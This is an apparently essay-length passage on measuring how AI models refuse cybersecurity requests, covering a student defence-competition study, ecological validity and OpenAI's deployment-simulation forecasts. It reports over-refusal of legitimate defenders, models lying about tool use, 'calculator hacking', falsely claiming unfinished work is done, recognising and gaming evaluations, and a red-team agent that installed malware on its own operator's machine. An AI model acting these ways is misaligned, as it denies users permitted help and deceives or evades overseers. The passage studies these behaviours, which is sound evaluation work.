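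But the low score for the word lists doesn't support that conclusion, because a yes-or-no feature that is rare will have a low AUC even when its effect is strong. A sensitive term appears in 36 of the 291 refused requests (12.4%) and in 82 of the 2,099 answered ones (3.9%). In about 85% of random pairs, both requests have a term or neither does, so the classifier has nothing to go on and scores half. It gets about 12% of pairs right and 3% wrong. For a feature of this kind, the calculation reduces to:

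AUC = 0.5 + (share of refused requests with the feature − share of answered requests with the feature) / 2

That gives 0.5 + (0.124 − 0.039) / 2, or about 0.54. Adding the authorization signals, using the approximate counts above, raises it to about 0.56. The published figure of 0.572 is therefore roughly what one would expect from the study's own refusal rates. Even if the models had refused all 118 requests with a sensitive term and only 173 others, for the same total of 291, the AUC for sensitive terms would have been only 0.70.

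The same reasoning applies to tasks. Some tasks have very high refusal rates, yet knowing the task barely helps to predict a refusal, probably because those tasks contain few requests. This is another reason to treat the 43.8% for system hardening with caution.

The embedding result shows that refusals followed something in the text of the requests, but not what, because an embedding also reflects vocabulary, topic and style. The study had no set of harmful requests to measure distance from, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the nature of the boundary is an open question. They also found that refused requests cluster together. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one.

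Repeated requests could inflate both results, and the paper doesn't mention removing duplicates. If a student asked almost the same thing three times and was refused each time, those requests would be one another's nearest neighbours. Some could also end up in the classifier's training data and others in its test data.

### How far to trust the refusal detector

The program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help" and "against our guidelines". Three of the researchers then labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with one another fairly well. The program matched their majority label on 80% of the replies. It flagged 50% of the sample as refusals, compared with 35% under the majority label.

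The program flagged 100 replies as refusals and the people flagged 70. The two disagreed on 40 replies, so the program must have wrongly flagged 35 and missed 5 real refusals. Because the program flagged too many replies, Campbell and colleagues describe their refusal rates as "conservative upper bounds".

That would follow if false alarms also outnumbered misses across all 2,390 conversations, but the sample can't have been typical of them. The paper describes the sample as random, yet the program flagged 12.2% of the full set, so a random 200 would have contained about 24 flagged replies, not 100. Most likely, the researchers drew 100 replies at random from the flagged ones and 100 from the rest, which is a sensible way to get enough refusals to check.

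If so, the two halves of the sample need different weights. In the flagged half, 65% were real refusals, which implies about 189 among all 291 flagged replies. In the unflagged half, 5% were refusals the program had missed, which implies about 105 among the other 2,099. The total is 294, or 12.3% of all conversations, almost the same as the published 12.2%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 16%, because each missed refusal in the sample represents about 21 in the full set. On this reading, 12.2% is a reasonable central estimate of the refusal rate, not an upper bound.

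However, the total is right only because two large errors cancel. About a third of the replies counted as refusals were not refusals, and about a third of the real refusals were not counted. The uncounted ones may well be polite deflections, since none of the listed phrases would match even the researchers' own example, "I'd recommend consulting a professional".

Comparisons between groups are less secure than the total, because the errors may not fall evenly, and the 2.72 ratio could move in either direction:

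- Suppose a flagged reply is equally likely to be a real refusal whether or not the request had a sensitive term, and an unflagged reply is equally likely to hide one. The corrected rates are then about 23% and 12%, and the ratio falls to 2.
- Suppose instead that the program catches the same share of real refusals in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of helpful replies. The corrected rates are then about 43% and 11%, and the ratio rises to 4.

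The program's errors may also be uneven across groups, because it counted any reply containing "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal. A model that examined a suspicious file, called it potentially malicious and explained how to remove it would have counted as refusing. Such false alarms would be most common in replies about malware and attack tools, so they could inflate the 34.3% for malware analysis and the rate for sensitive terms. To settle this, the researchers would need to report the hand-labelled sample separately for each group.

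### What the 2,390 conversations are

Campbell and colleagues describe their data as both 2,390 conversations and 2,390 prompts. It is unclear whether these were 2,390 different requests or a smaller number sent to several models. The refusal counts and the chi-square fit a total of 2,390 replies, whereas sending 2,390 different requests to all three models would have produced 7,170.

Alternatively, about 800 requests may each have gone to all three models. The total, the number with a sensitive term and the number with both features would then all be multiples of three, but none of the reported counts (2,390, 118 and 10) is. A few lost replies could explain this. Otherwise, some requests went to only one or two of the models.

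The answer matters most for the comparison between models. Campbell and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused three times as often as Llama 3.3 "in identical defensive contexts". If the models received different requests, some of that gap may come from differences in what students asked them. For instance, students who found one model better at technical work might have asked it their questions about malware.

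An appendix introduces the refused password request as a student's original query to the open-source model, which suggests that the students did talk to the models live. If so, the conversations most likely date from the 2025 competition, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, after that spring's final, and the paper appeared before the 2026 final. The paper doesn't give the year or the number of teams, or explain how students got access to the models. NCCDC's 2026 rules allow only online resources that are free and open to every team, so under similar rules students could not have relied on their own paid subscriptions.

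The paper also never reports the correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, although the researchers wrote in the methods section that they had calculated it using Spearman's method, which compares rankings. This was the study's only direct test of whether refusals hurt the defenders. Without it, the claim that safety training "degrade[s] legitimate defensive capacity" rests on the refusals themselves, not on any measured loss of services or points.

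That test would have been weak in any case, because a national final has so few teams. With ten teams, a Spearman correlation must be at least about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Stronger teams might also ask more advanced questions and so be refused more often, which would hide any harm the refusals did. A better test would compare, incident by incident, how long students took to fix a problem after a refusal and after an answer.

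### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the study on newer models. The nearest evidence is in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the leading models of early 2026 still made inconsistent decisions about cybersecurity requests. It doesn't use the competition's requests, so it can't show whether the 12.2% has risen or fallen.

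They also disagree with the competition study about the remedy. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about the user's intent and authorization, while Linder and colleagues would judge a request by its technical content rather than the user's stated purpose. They would weigh how much an answer contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is and how complex the task is against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. Their approach has an advantage wherever the model sees only text, because a model can't verify who sent a message from the message alone. The case for relying on authorization is much stronger where a developer can verify the user separately. By spring 2026, The Star reports, both Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting some of their most capable technology to trusted organisations.

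The 2026 final offers some anecdotal evidence about newer systems. On the defending side, a team of up to 32 of Anthropic's AI agents finished seventh of 11. A year earlier, Claude had come 10th of 28 in a regional qualifier, where Anthropic says the attackers went easier on it than on the students. On the attacking side in 2026, two red team members asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to organise and carry out attacks on the network, and it kept working while they went out for lunch. One of the red team's agents started installing malware on its own operator's machine, but The Star reports no refusals. Experienced professionals may know how to word a request to avoid a refusal, so none of this shows how the same models would have treated a student's question.

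More recent competitions could supply the requests for a proper comparison. *swarnam at wrccdc regionals*, an account of the 2026 Western regional by qweary, a red team member, describes plans that could have given as many as 48 student defenders access to Claude. If the organisers kept those conversations, researchers could replay every request on the same set of models and have people check the refusals separately for each group.

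## Ecological validity and how far an exercise resembles the job

Replaying the competition's requests on newer models would show how those models treat students in a competition. It might not show how they treat a hospital's security team. That depends on the test's ecological validity, which is how well behaviour in the test carries over to the intended setting.

A realistic test can still have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures what the tester wants to measure. This happens, for example, if a refusal detector counts every reply containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal. A realistic test can also have poor predictive validity, which is the degree to which a score predicts a later result, such as the share of requests the model refuses in its first month at the hospital. Some researchers treat ecological and predictive validity as parts of construct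 validity. For a refusal test it helps to separate them, because improving the detector doesn't make an exercise done by students more like professional work.

For *Measuring What Matters*, 29 specialists examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the purpose. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, typically for concepts such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them coded.

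At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easiest to get. Most exercise logs are also convenience samples, because evaluators use records from competitions whose organisers will share them rather than sampling at random from all the situations in which people defend networks.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail proportions. They object to treating refusal rates as if they measured real-world outcomes, and recommend weighting each result by how common that type of request is. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of sexual ones, a sevenfold gap. But sexual requests were over 100 times as common in WildChat, so by their formula the model would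 answer about 800 times as many of them. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual requests, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

### Brunswik's original idea

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a much narrower meaning than it has now. People infer distance from visual cues, and a cue's ecological validity was its correlation with the thing it signals. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) gives a doctoral student's early results from randomly chosen magazine photographs. An object's height in the picture correlated with its real distance at about 0.6, but its brightness correlated at only about 0.2.

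Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for making experiments resemble the conditions they are about. He argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about people in general should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. He thought sampling situations might matter even more, because people are probably more alike than situations are. He found that studies of how well people judge others by appearance used many judges but few people to judge. In one study, 274 judges assessed 12 children, and in another, 323 judges watched films of 15 students. One psychologist even cited a newspaper story in which a crowd failed to tell a railway president from a criminal, but two faces can't support a conclusion about faces in general, however large the crowd.

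Brunswik's alternative took a lot of work. An assistant followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at irregular moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Across the 93 situations in the main analysis, her estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the measured sizes. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes random sampling of this kind as the method Brunswik preferred.

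They also explain why he distrusted experiments that cross every value of one variable with every value of another. Such designs remove the natural links between variables and can produce combinations that never occur in real life. Test sets made from templates do the same. HolisticBias, for example, presumably includes many sentences that nobody would type.

An exercise log comes closer to Brunswik's study because participants decide what to ask as questions come up in their work. But the organisers choose the participants' work, and they don't choose it at random.

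During the Second World War, military recruits took a depth-perception test in which they lined up rods at equal distances, with almost nothing to guide them except the use of both eyes. The results had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing a plane. Brunswik blamed the test's lack of realistic cues, but he also accepted that a test that looks nothing like the job may be the better choice if its scores predict performance better.

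### The dispute over the term

Most researchers now use "ecological validity" for roughly what Brunswik called representative design. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) calls this a corruption of both ideas and dismisses "the real world" as an absurd concept. Hammond wants researchers to generalise only to the circumstances they have sampled. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) say that critics often dismiss experiments as ecologically invalid without explaining how they judged this. They advise researchers to name the particular setting they care about.

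Others object less to the term's change in meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defends letting terms evolve, though it too warns against using "ecological validity" as a "checkbox" for one's own work or a "cudgel" against other people's. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both meanings, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment.

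Kihlstrom's point matters for tests of refusal, because a model also has to judge by cues. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who ask a public chatbot about security intend harm. Twenty of those 50 use a sensitive term such as "payload", and so do 95 of the other 950. The term is then a weak cue, with a correlation of about 0.2 with harmful intent, and its use raises the chance of such intent from 5% to 17%. A model that treats the term as a warning sign would therefore sometimes be right in public use, but it would always be wrong in a competition where every user is a legitimate defender.

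The advice to name a setting is also easy to neglect. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 studies that test models with profiles of imaginary users. Profiles drawn from real conversations looked the most realistic, but the reviewers argue that judging how representative they are requires knowing the task and the population of interest. In 43% of the studies, the population was people in general.

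### Comparing an exercise with the job

*Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, a paper on acoustics, examines whether an experiment's participants, conditions and task are representative. For an exercise meant to resemble the work of staff who defend their company's network with help from an AI assistant, it is useful to divide the conditions into pressure, tools and consequences.

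| | Live defence competition | CTF contest | Tabletop drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Students, some new to the field | Often students | Students or an organisation's own staff |
| Tasks | Running, repairing and reporting on a network | Solving puzzles with a known answer | Deciding what to do and whom to tell |
| Pressure | Live attackers | A deadline and a scoreboard | Scripted messages that keep arriving |
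| Tools | Working machines | Working software | Simulated tools or none |
| Consequences | Lost points | Lost points | Criticism afterwards |

A live competition resembles the job fairly closely in its tasks, pressure and tools, but not in its people or consequences. A tabletop drill that a company runs for its own staff involves the people who do the job, but they have no real machines to repair.

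Even when an exercise's tasks look like those of the job, their proportions can differ. Professional hackers attack throughout the national competition, so a strange program on a server may well be theirs, whereas on an ordinary day at a company such a program is more likely to be an update or a colleague's script. Brunswik warned against oversampling rare situations in this way, and Dhami and colleagues quote his comparison of an unrepresentative experiment to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

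A log from a network under constant attack probably contains more of the requests that models tend to refuse. The mix of tasks probably affects refusals more than vocabulary does, since sensitive terms accounted for only a small share of refusals in the student competition study.

CTF puzzles also differ from the job because their authors choose problems that players can solve in the time available. *Measuring What Matters* gives a parallel example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

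The pressure of an exercise is more like that of a real break-in than that of a normal working day, when staff presumably have time to word a question carefully. The assistant used in an exercise may also be a different product from the one staff use at work. A company can connect its assistant to its own alerts and tell it that the users are security staff, and either could change what the model refuses.

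The difference in consequences probably affects prompts too. Someone who could bring down a payroll system has more reason to ask whether a command is safe before running it. Staff may also remove customers' details from text before pasting it into a prompt, or not paste it at all. Students defending a fictional company have no real customers' details to protect, so their prompts may give a model more evidence of what they are doing.

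### Who was playing in the campus CTF

The people who take part can affect how closely an exercise resembles the job, as in the CTF that Tang and colleagues studied on a university campus. Of the 41 participants, 34 were undergraduates, six were graduate students and one was still at school. The researchers used participants' ratings of their own skills to class three as experts in the subjects the puzzles covered, 16 as intermediate and 22 as novices or people with no expertise. Seventeen had never played in a CTF before. The 2,299 messages came from 168 chat logs, which 38 of the participants produced with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. Newer models have since superseded all three.

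Before the contest, 80% of the participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, they most often delegated whole tasks to it, typically by pasting in the full puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". Delegation typically made up 38% of a participant's activity. Three habits that were more collaborative (refining an answer together, asking the assistant to check an answer, and rejecting its suggestions) averaged 16%, although between 41% and 63% of participants had expected to use each. Shares of people and shares of activity are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people are poor at predicting how they will use an assistant under pressure.

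Delegation also makes the log a poorer source of natural wording. The researchers counted 210 times when a player handed over a full puzzle, in a contest with only 17 puzzles. The puzzle's author wrote nearly all the words in such a prompt, so an evaluation set built from these prompts would be mostly repeated copies of 17 texts. Weaker teams added to the repetition by resubmitting puzzles in the hope of a better answer.

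Tang and colleagues report that 91% of guardrail errors, in which a model's safety rules kept it from completing a task, occurred in the logs of novice AI users. Novices, including people with no AI experience, made up only 22 of the 41 participants. One participant simply asked for a target's social security number, and the model refused. Novices also completed only 27% of the tasks with a known outcome, compared with 62% for people who knew AI well.

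The evidence on refusals is thin, however. The study's codebook lists only 19 guardrail errors, and no whole number out of 19 comes to 91%, since 17 would be 89% and 18 would be 95%. The researchers may have adjusted the percentage for how much each person wrote, but they don't say so. With so few cases, two or three persistent players could account for much of the pattern. One researcher did the main labelling, and Tang and colleagues do not claim that their results generalise statistically to other groups.

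Still, the pattern is plausible, and it means a refusal rate depends partly on who was playing. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests from novices and 2% from experts. It would refuse 8.4% of all requests in a log where novices sent 80% of them, but only 3.6% in a company where novices send 20%. An evaluator could correct for this with the kind of weighting Yu and colleagues recommend, but only if the organisers had recorded each player's experience.

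The correction could also go the other way, because strong players in a defence competition may get more refusals than beginners. An evaluator would need to measure the difference in each exercise.

### The case for and against exercises

The strongest argument for exercises is that they capture requests nobody planned. If players can't foresee how they will use an assistant in a contest that is about to start, a researcher writing their prompts for them is unlikely to do better. Participants also write under real time pressure. In the campus CTF, the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the player sending back the result was 23 seconds. A researcher can imitate hurried wording but has to guess what people would leave out.

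The organisers of an exercise can also tell an evaluator which attack was under way, which machines it affected and which side the user was on. With a public log such as WildChat, the evaluator usually has to infer these facts from the conversation. Hammond predicted in 1998 that recordings would make representative design practical, for instance by letting researchers replay radar images to weather forecasters. Replaying an exercise log to an AI model applies the same idea.

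Players in a competition do what earns points, which may not match what they would do at work. Organisers compress attacks that could take months in a company into a few days, so that every team has something to defend against. The players are mostly students, whose questions to an assistant may be more basic or less careful than a professional's. An evaluator can correct for some of these differences, but only with data on how professionals use an assistant, and an evaluator with plenty of that data has less need of the exercise.

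Brunswik's complaint about sampling is harder to answer. The 2,390 conversations in the student competition study apparently all come from one competition, with one fictional company and one group of attackers. As a sample of situations, that is even smaller than the 15 films shown to 323 judges. By Hammond's rule, the results apply only to that competition, however many requests are collected from it. For a claim about network defence in general, 50 requests from each of ten varied exercises would be better evidence than 5,000 from one.

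Exercises are therefore more convincing as a source of requests than as a basis for estimating how often those requests are made or refused at work. One competition can show that defenders ask for a certain kind of help, in words a researcher might not have chosen, and that a model refuses them, but it can't establish how often that will happen in a company.

### AI systems as competitors

The exercises are also changing. In the 2026 national final, Anthropic's AI agents defended a network with little human help, but they faced different opponents from the students. According to The Star, the two red team members who relied on Claude Code, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the agents' network, while the rest attacked the student teams. Part of the contest was therefore AI against AI, and the ranking only roughly compares the agents with the students.

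Logs of such a contest would be very different from a list of questions and answers. While Cowen was out buying lunch, one of his agents noticed that the defenders had loaded new software onto a machine. It found the software's default password in a database, broke in and shared the password with the other agents. Cowen had not asked for any of those steps individually. The log might contain one broad instruction from a person, followed by a long series of actions that a model chose.

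To replay that record with a new model, an evaluator would need a working copy of the network, because the model would take different steps and the network would have to respond to them. The evaluator would also have to score more than the model's first reply, since the model might accept the instruction and then refuse an hour later, when it had to use the password.

Players have good reason to delegate more. Tang and colleagues also ran four AI agent systems on the campus puzzles, with three models each. The best combination solved 12 of the 17 puzzles and scored enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model fees. When its developers went back to the five unsolved puzzles and gave it occasional hints, it solved two more, enough for first place.

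As people hand over more of the work to AI agents, the logs will contain less of the human wording that evaluators want, and many of the messages will be between agents. Those messages would be useful for testing how a model treats requests from another agent, but much less useful for testing how it treats a worried defender. If companies also come to rely on agents, logs of students typing questions one at a time will resemble the job less each year.

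## Whether recorded requests predict real use better than written ones

Evaluators can measure how well a test predicts real use by recording a forecast before a model's release and comparing it with what happens afterwards. OpenAI has done this by replaying ChatGPT conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation and made public in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare its forecasts with those from two cheaper methods. No one appears to have published the same check for an exercise log, but OpenAI's results help show when a log is useful for prediction.

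### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of failure, such as hateful content or a false account of what a tool did. If 25 in every 100,000 replies contain hateful content, the researchers forecast the same rate for GPT-5.4's replies after release. Once the model is out, they run the same checks on its real conversations.

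The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests sent directly to the models by other software. The forecasts are therefore about consumer use of ChatGPT, and a company's security team might use the same model very differently.

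Each simulation covers a single reply, although in real use a poor reply changes what the user types next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four such cases and the difficult prompts in two. The gap was narrower over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, where the simulation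 was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

Three of the difficult set's six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a 0.0% failure rate on the set's extremism prompts, so the set could not show any change. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the difficult set seven, a much less impressive lead.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or about 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

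| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The second alternative to the simulation was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but they did not do better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. That score depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and the simulation would have done better on it if fabricated facts were left out.

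OpenAI emphasises the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was the more accurate forecast for eight of those, but for only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, and a forecast of "no change" is always wrong by at least that factor when one does.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors persisted, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real setups rather than changes in what users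 asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed. An evaluator who replays an exercise log without the original tools or standing instructions could make similar errors.

Williams and colleagues also made only some of their forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved their software and registered a second set in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the figures for both rival methods. The March forecasts beat the difficult prompts on seven of nine kinds of content, but an average lead that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. After the changes, that probability is about 5%, and they say this should not count as confirmation.

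In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI said it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since it made them. It also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content about as often as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

### Why authentic prompts can forecast badly

OpenAI also took the difficult prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, choosing ones in which earlier models had misbehaved. Both sets in the comparison therefore had authentic wording, which was not enough on its own to produce good forecasts. They differed in how they were selected, since the other set was drawn at random.

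A set of prompts chosen because models failed on them in the past exaggerates how often models fail in real use. GPT-5.1 failed on 29.4% of the difficult harassment prompts, but only 0.07% of its real replies contained harassment. Williams and colleagues used three earlier models to work out how to convert failure rates on the difficult prompts into real rates. The resulting forecasts could be badly wrong. On prompts about non-violent crime, the failure rate fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to 0.0% with GPT-5.4, which gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. A new model can stop making its predecessors' mistakes and still make others that the old prompts don't test for.

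The study does not directly compare recorded requests with invented ones. That would require a third set, written by a model to match the mix of topics and conversation lengths in real use. If forecasts from that set were as good as the simulation's, representative sampling would explain the simulation's success, and real wording would add little. For now, there is better evidence that representative sampling improves forecasts than that real wording does.

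Exercise logs are authentic too, but they are not a sample of ordinary use because organisers set the participants' tasks. Nobody screens the logs for requests that earlier models handled badly, so they avoid that bias of the difficult prompts. A competition log may come close to a representative sample of requests in the next competition with the same format. Organisers could test this by replaying this year's log on the model that students will use next year, publishing the expected refusal rate, and comparing it with the actual rate after the competition.

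Such a forecast would not need 100,000 conversations, because refusals were common in the student competition study. A behaviour as rare as calculator hacking, at 35 cases per 100,000 replies, would probably appear at most once in a log of that study's size.

However, refusal is not among the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked. The closest is asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, and the forecast for that was fairly good. Replay may well work better for refusals than for failures that involve tools, because a refusal usually depends only on the conversation so far, but no published study has checked this.

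### Public logs as a substitute for private ones

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

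That is a respectable result for conversations collected in 2023 and 2024, with models far weaker than today's. Older public logs are also more likely to be in models' training data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that even calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at about its rate in real use. OpenAI first saw that behaviour in GPT-5.1, long after the WildChat users had typed their questions, so old requests can reveal faults first seen in later models.

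Individual forecasts could still be far off. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of them fell within about 11 times the real rate, which is a very wide margin for deciding whether to release a model.

The forecasts were worst for six behaviours connected with agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out long tasks. These behaviours include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those for the other behaviours. A few extreme cases probably inflate that figure, since they report an average error of 3.6 times for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. A second measure, which allows for small counts, also shows significantly worse forecasts for the six. This is probably because WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages,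 and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

A log of students' questions to a chatbot would probably have the same weakness if an evaluator used it to forecast how an agent will behave on a company's network. An agent's log could be better, but replaying it requires something to answer the agent's commands. For tests on its own programmers' work, OpenAI uses a language model to simulate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. With these aids, a judge asked to pick the real session out of a pair was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without them.

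OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A competition network would be harder to simulate than a code repository, because human attackers respond to what the defenders do.

Recent data also helps. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. An annual competition lasting a few days can't show week-to-week variation.

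### What written tests do better

A simulation can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a run of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. A written test can create the dangerous situation every time, for instance by giving a model both a reason and an opportunity to delete a company's backups. OpenAI continues to use such tests for rare and severe risks.

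Writing the requests also lets researchers target a narrow kind of mistake, which is how tests of over-refusal developed. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, from 2024, included harmless cybersecurity requests that sound like requests for help with an attack, and measured how often models refused them. OR-Bench, released the same year by Cui and colleagues, covered ten subjects with 80,000 prompts. A language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful. It includes a subset of about 1,000 prompts that strong models often refused. Sets like these let researchers compare models on over-refusal before anyone had published suitable logs. But their makers chose prompts likely to provoke refusals, so a model that refuses 20% of them does not necessarily refuse 20% of legitimate requests in real use.

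Written tests may still rank models well. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic updated in *Petri 2.0* (2026), has one model probe the model under test by playing the user and the tools in an invented scenario. Another model scores the result. Sheahan and Carroll compared published Petri scores with their own WildChat results, for which GPT-5.4 flagged anything it considered misaligned in replies to 10,000 conversations. For the eleven models in both sets of scores, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

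This is surprising, because Petri looks for deception and other serious misconduct in elaborate scenarios, while WildChat is mostly small talk and everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them:

- Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to serious situations.
- Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, in which case neither method says much about serious misconduct.

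Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, and any two measures on which newer models do better will tend to rank a mix of old and new models alike. A fairer test would compare models released within a few months of each other. A hospital can use a good ranking to choose between models, but not to predict how many of its security team's requests the chosen model will refuse.

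### Whether models can tell a replay from a test

Another argument for recorded requests concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test results can be useless for predicting real use if the model behaves differently in tests. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the original model's written reasoning for mentions of an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

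| Source of the conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

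On the traditional tests, the detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of runs as tests. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". But a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In one of the scheming tests, which measured over-refusal by agents, the detector labelled every run as a test, but the model's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 0.63% of them.

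However, a model may recognize an evaluation without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models all distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment, regardless of what they write.

The replay was also an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started. An exercise log usually contains replies from an older assistant with a different style, and a new model might detect the mismatch.

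Either the task or the environment might reveal to a model that it is being tested, and the UK AI Security Institute has separated the two. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues reran tasks from their own staff's Claude Code sessions in a simulated environment. The best model could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones only 62% of the time, and most models did no better than chance. The models more easily spotted simulations in the same environment when the scenarios offered a chance to sabotage safety research, so a realistic environment can't fully disguise an unusual task.

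### Making synthetic tests harder to spot

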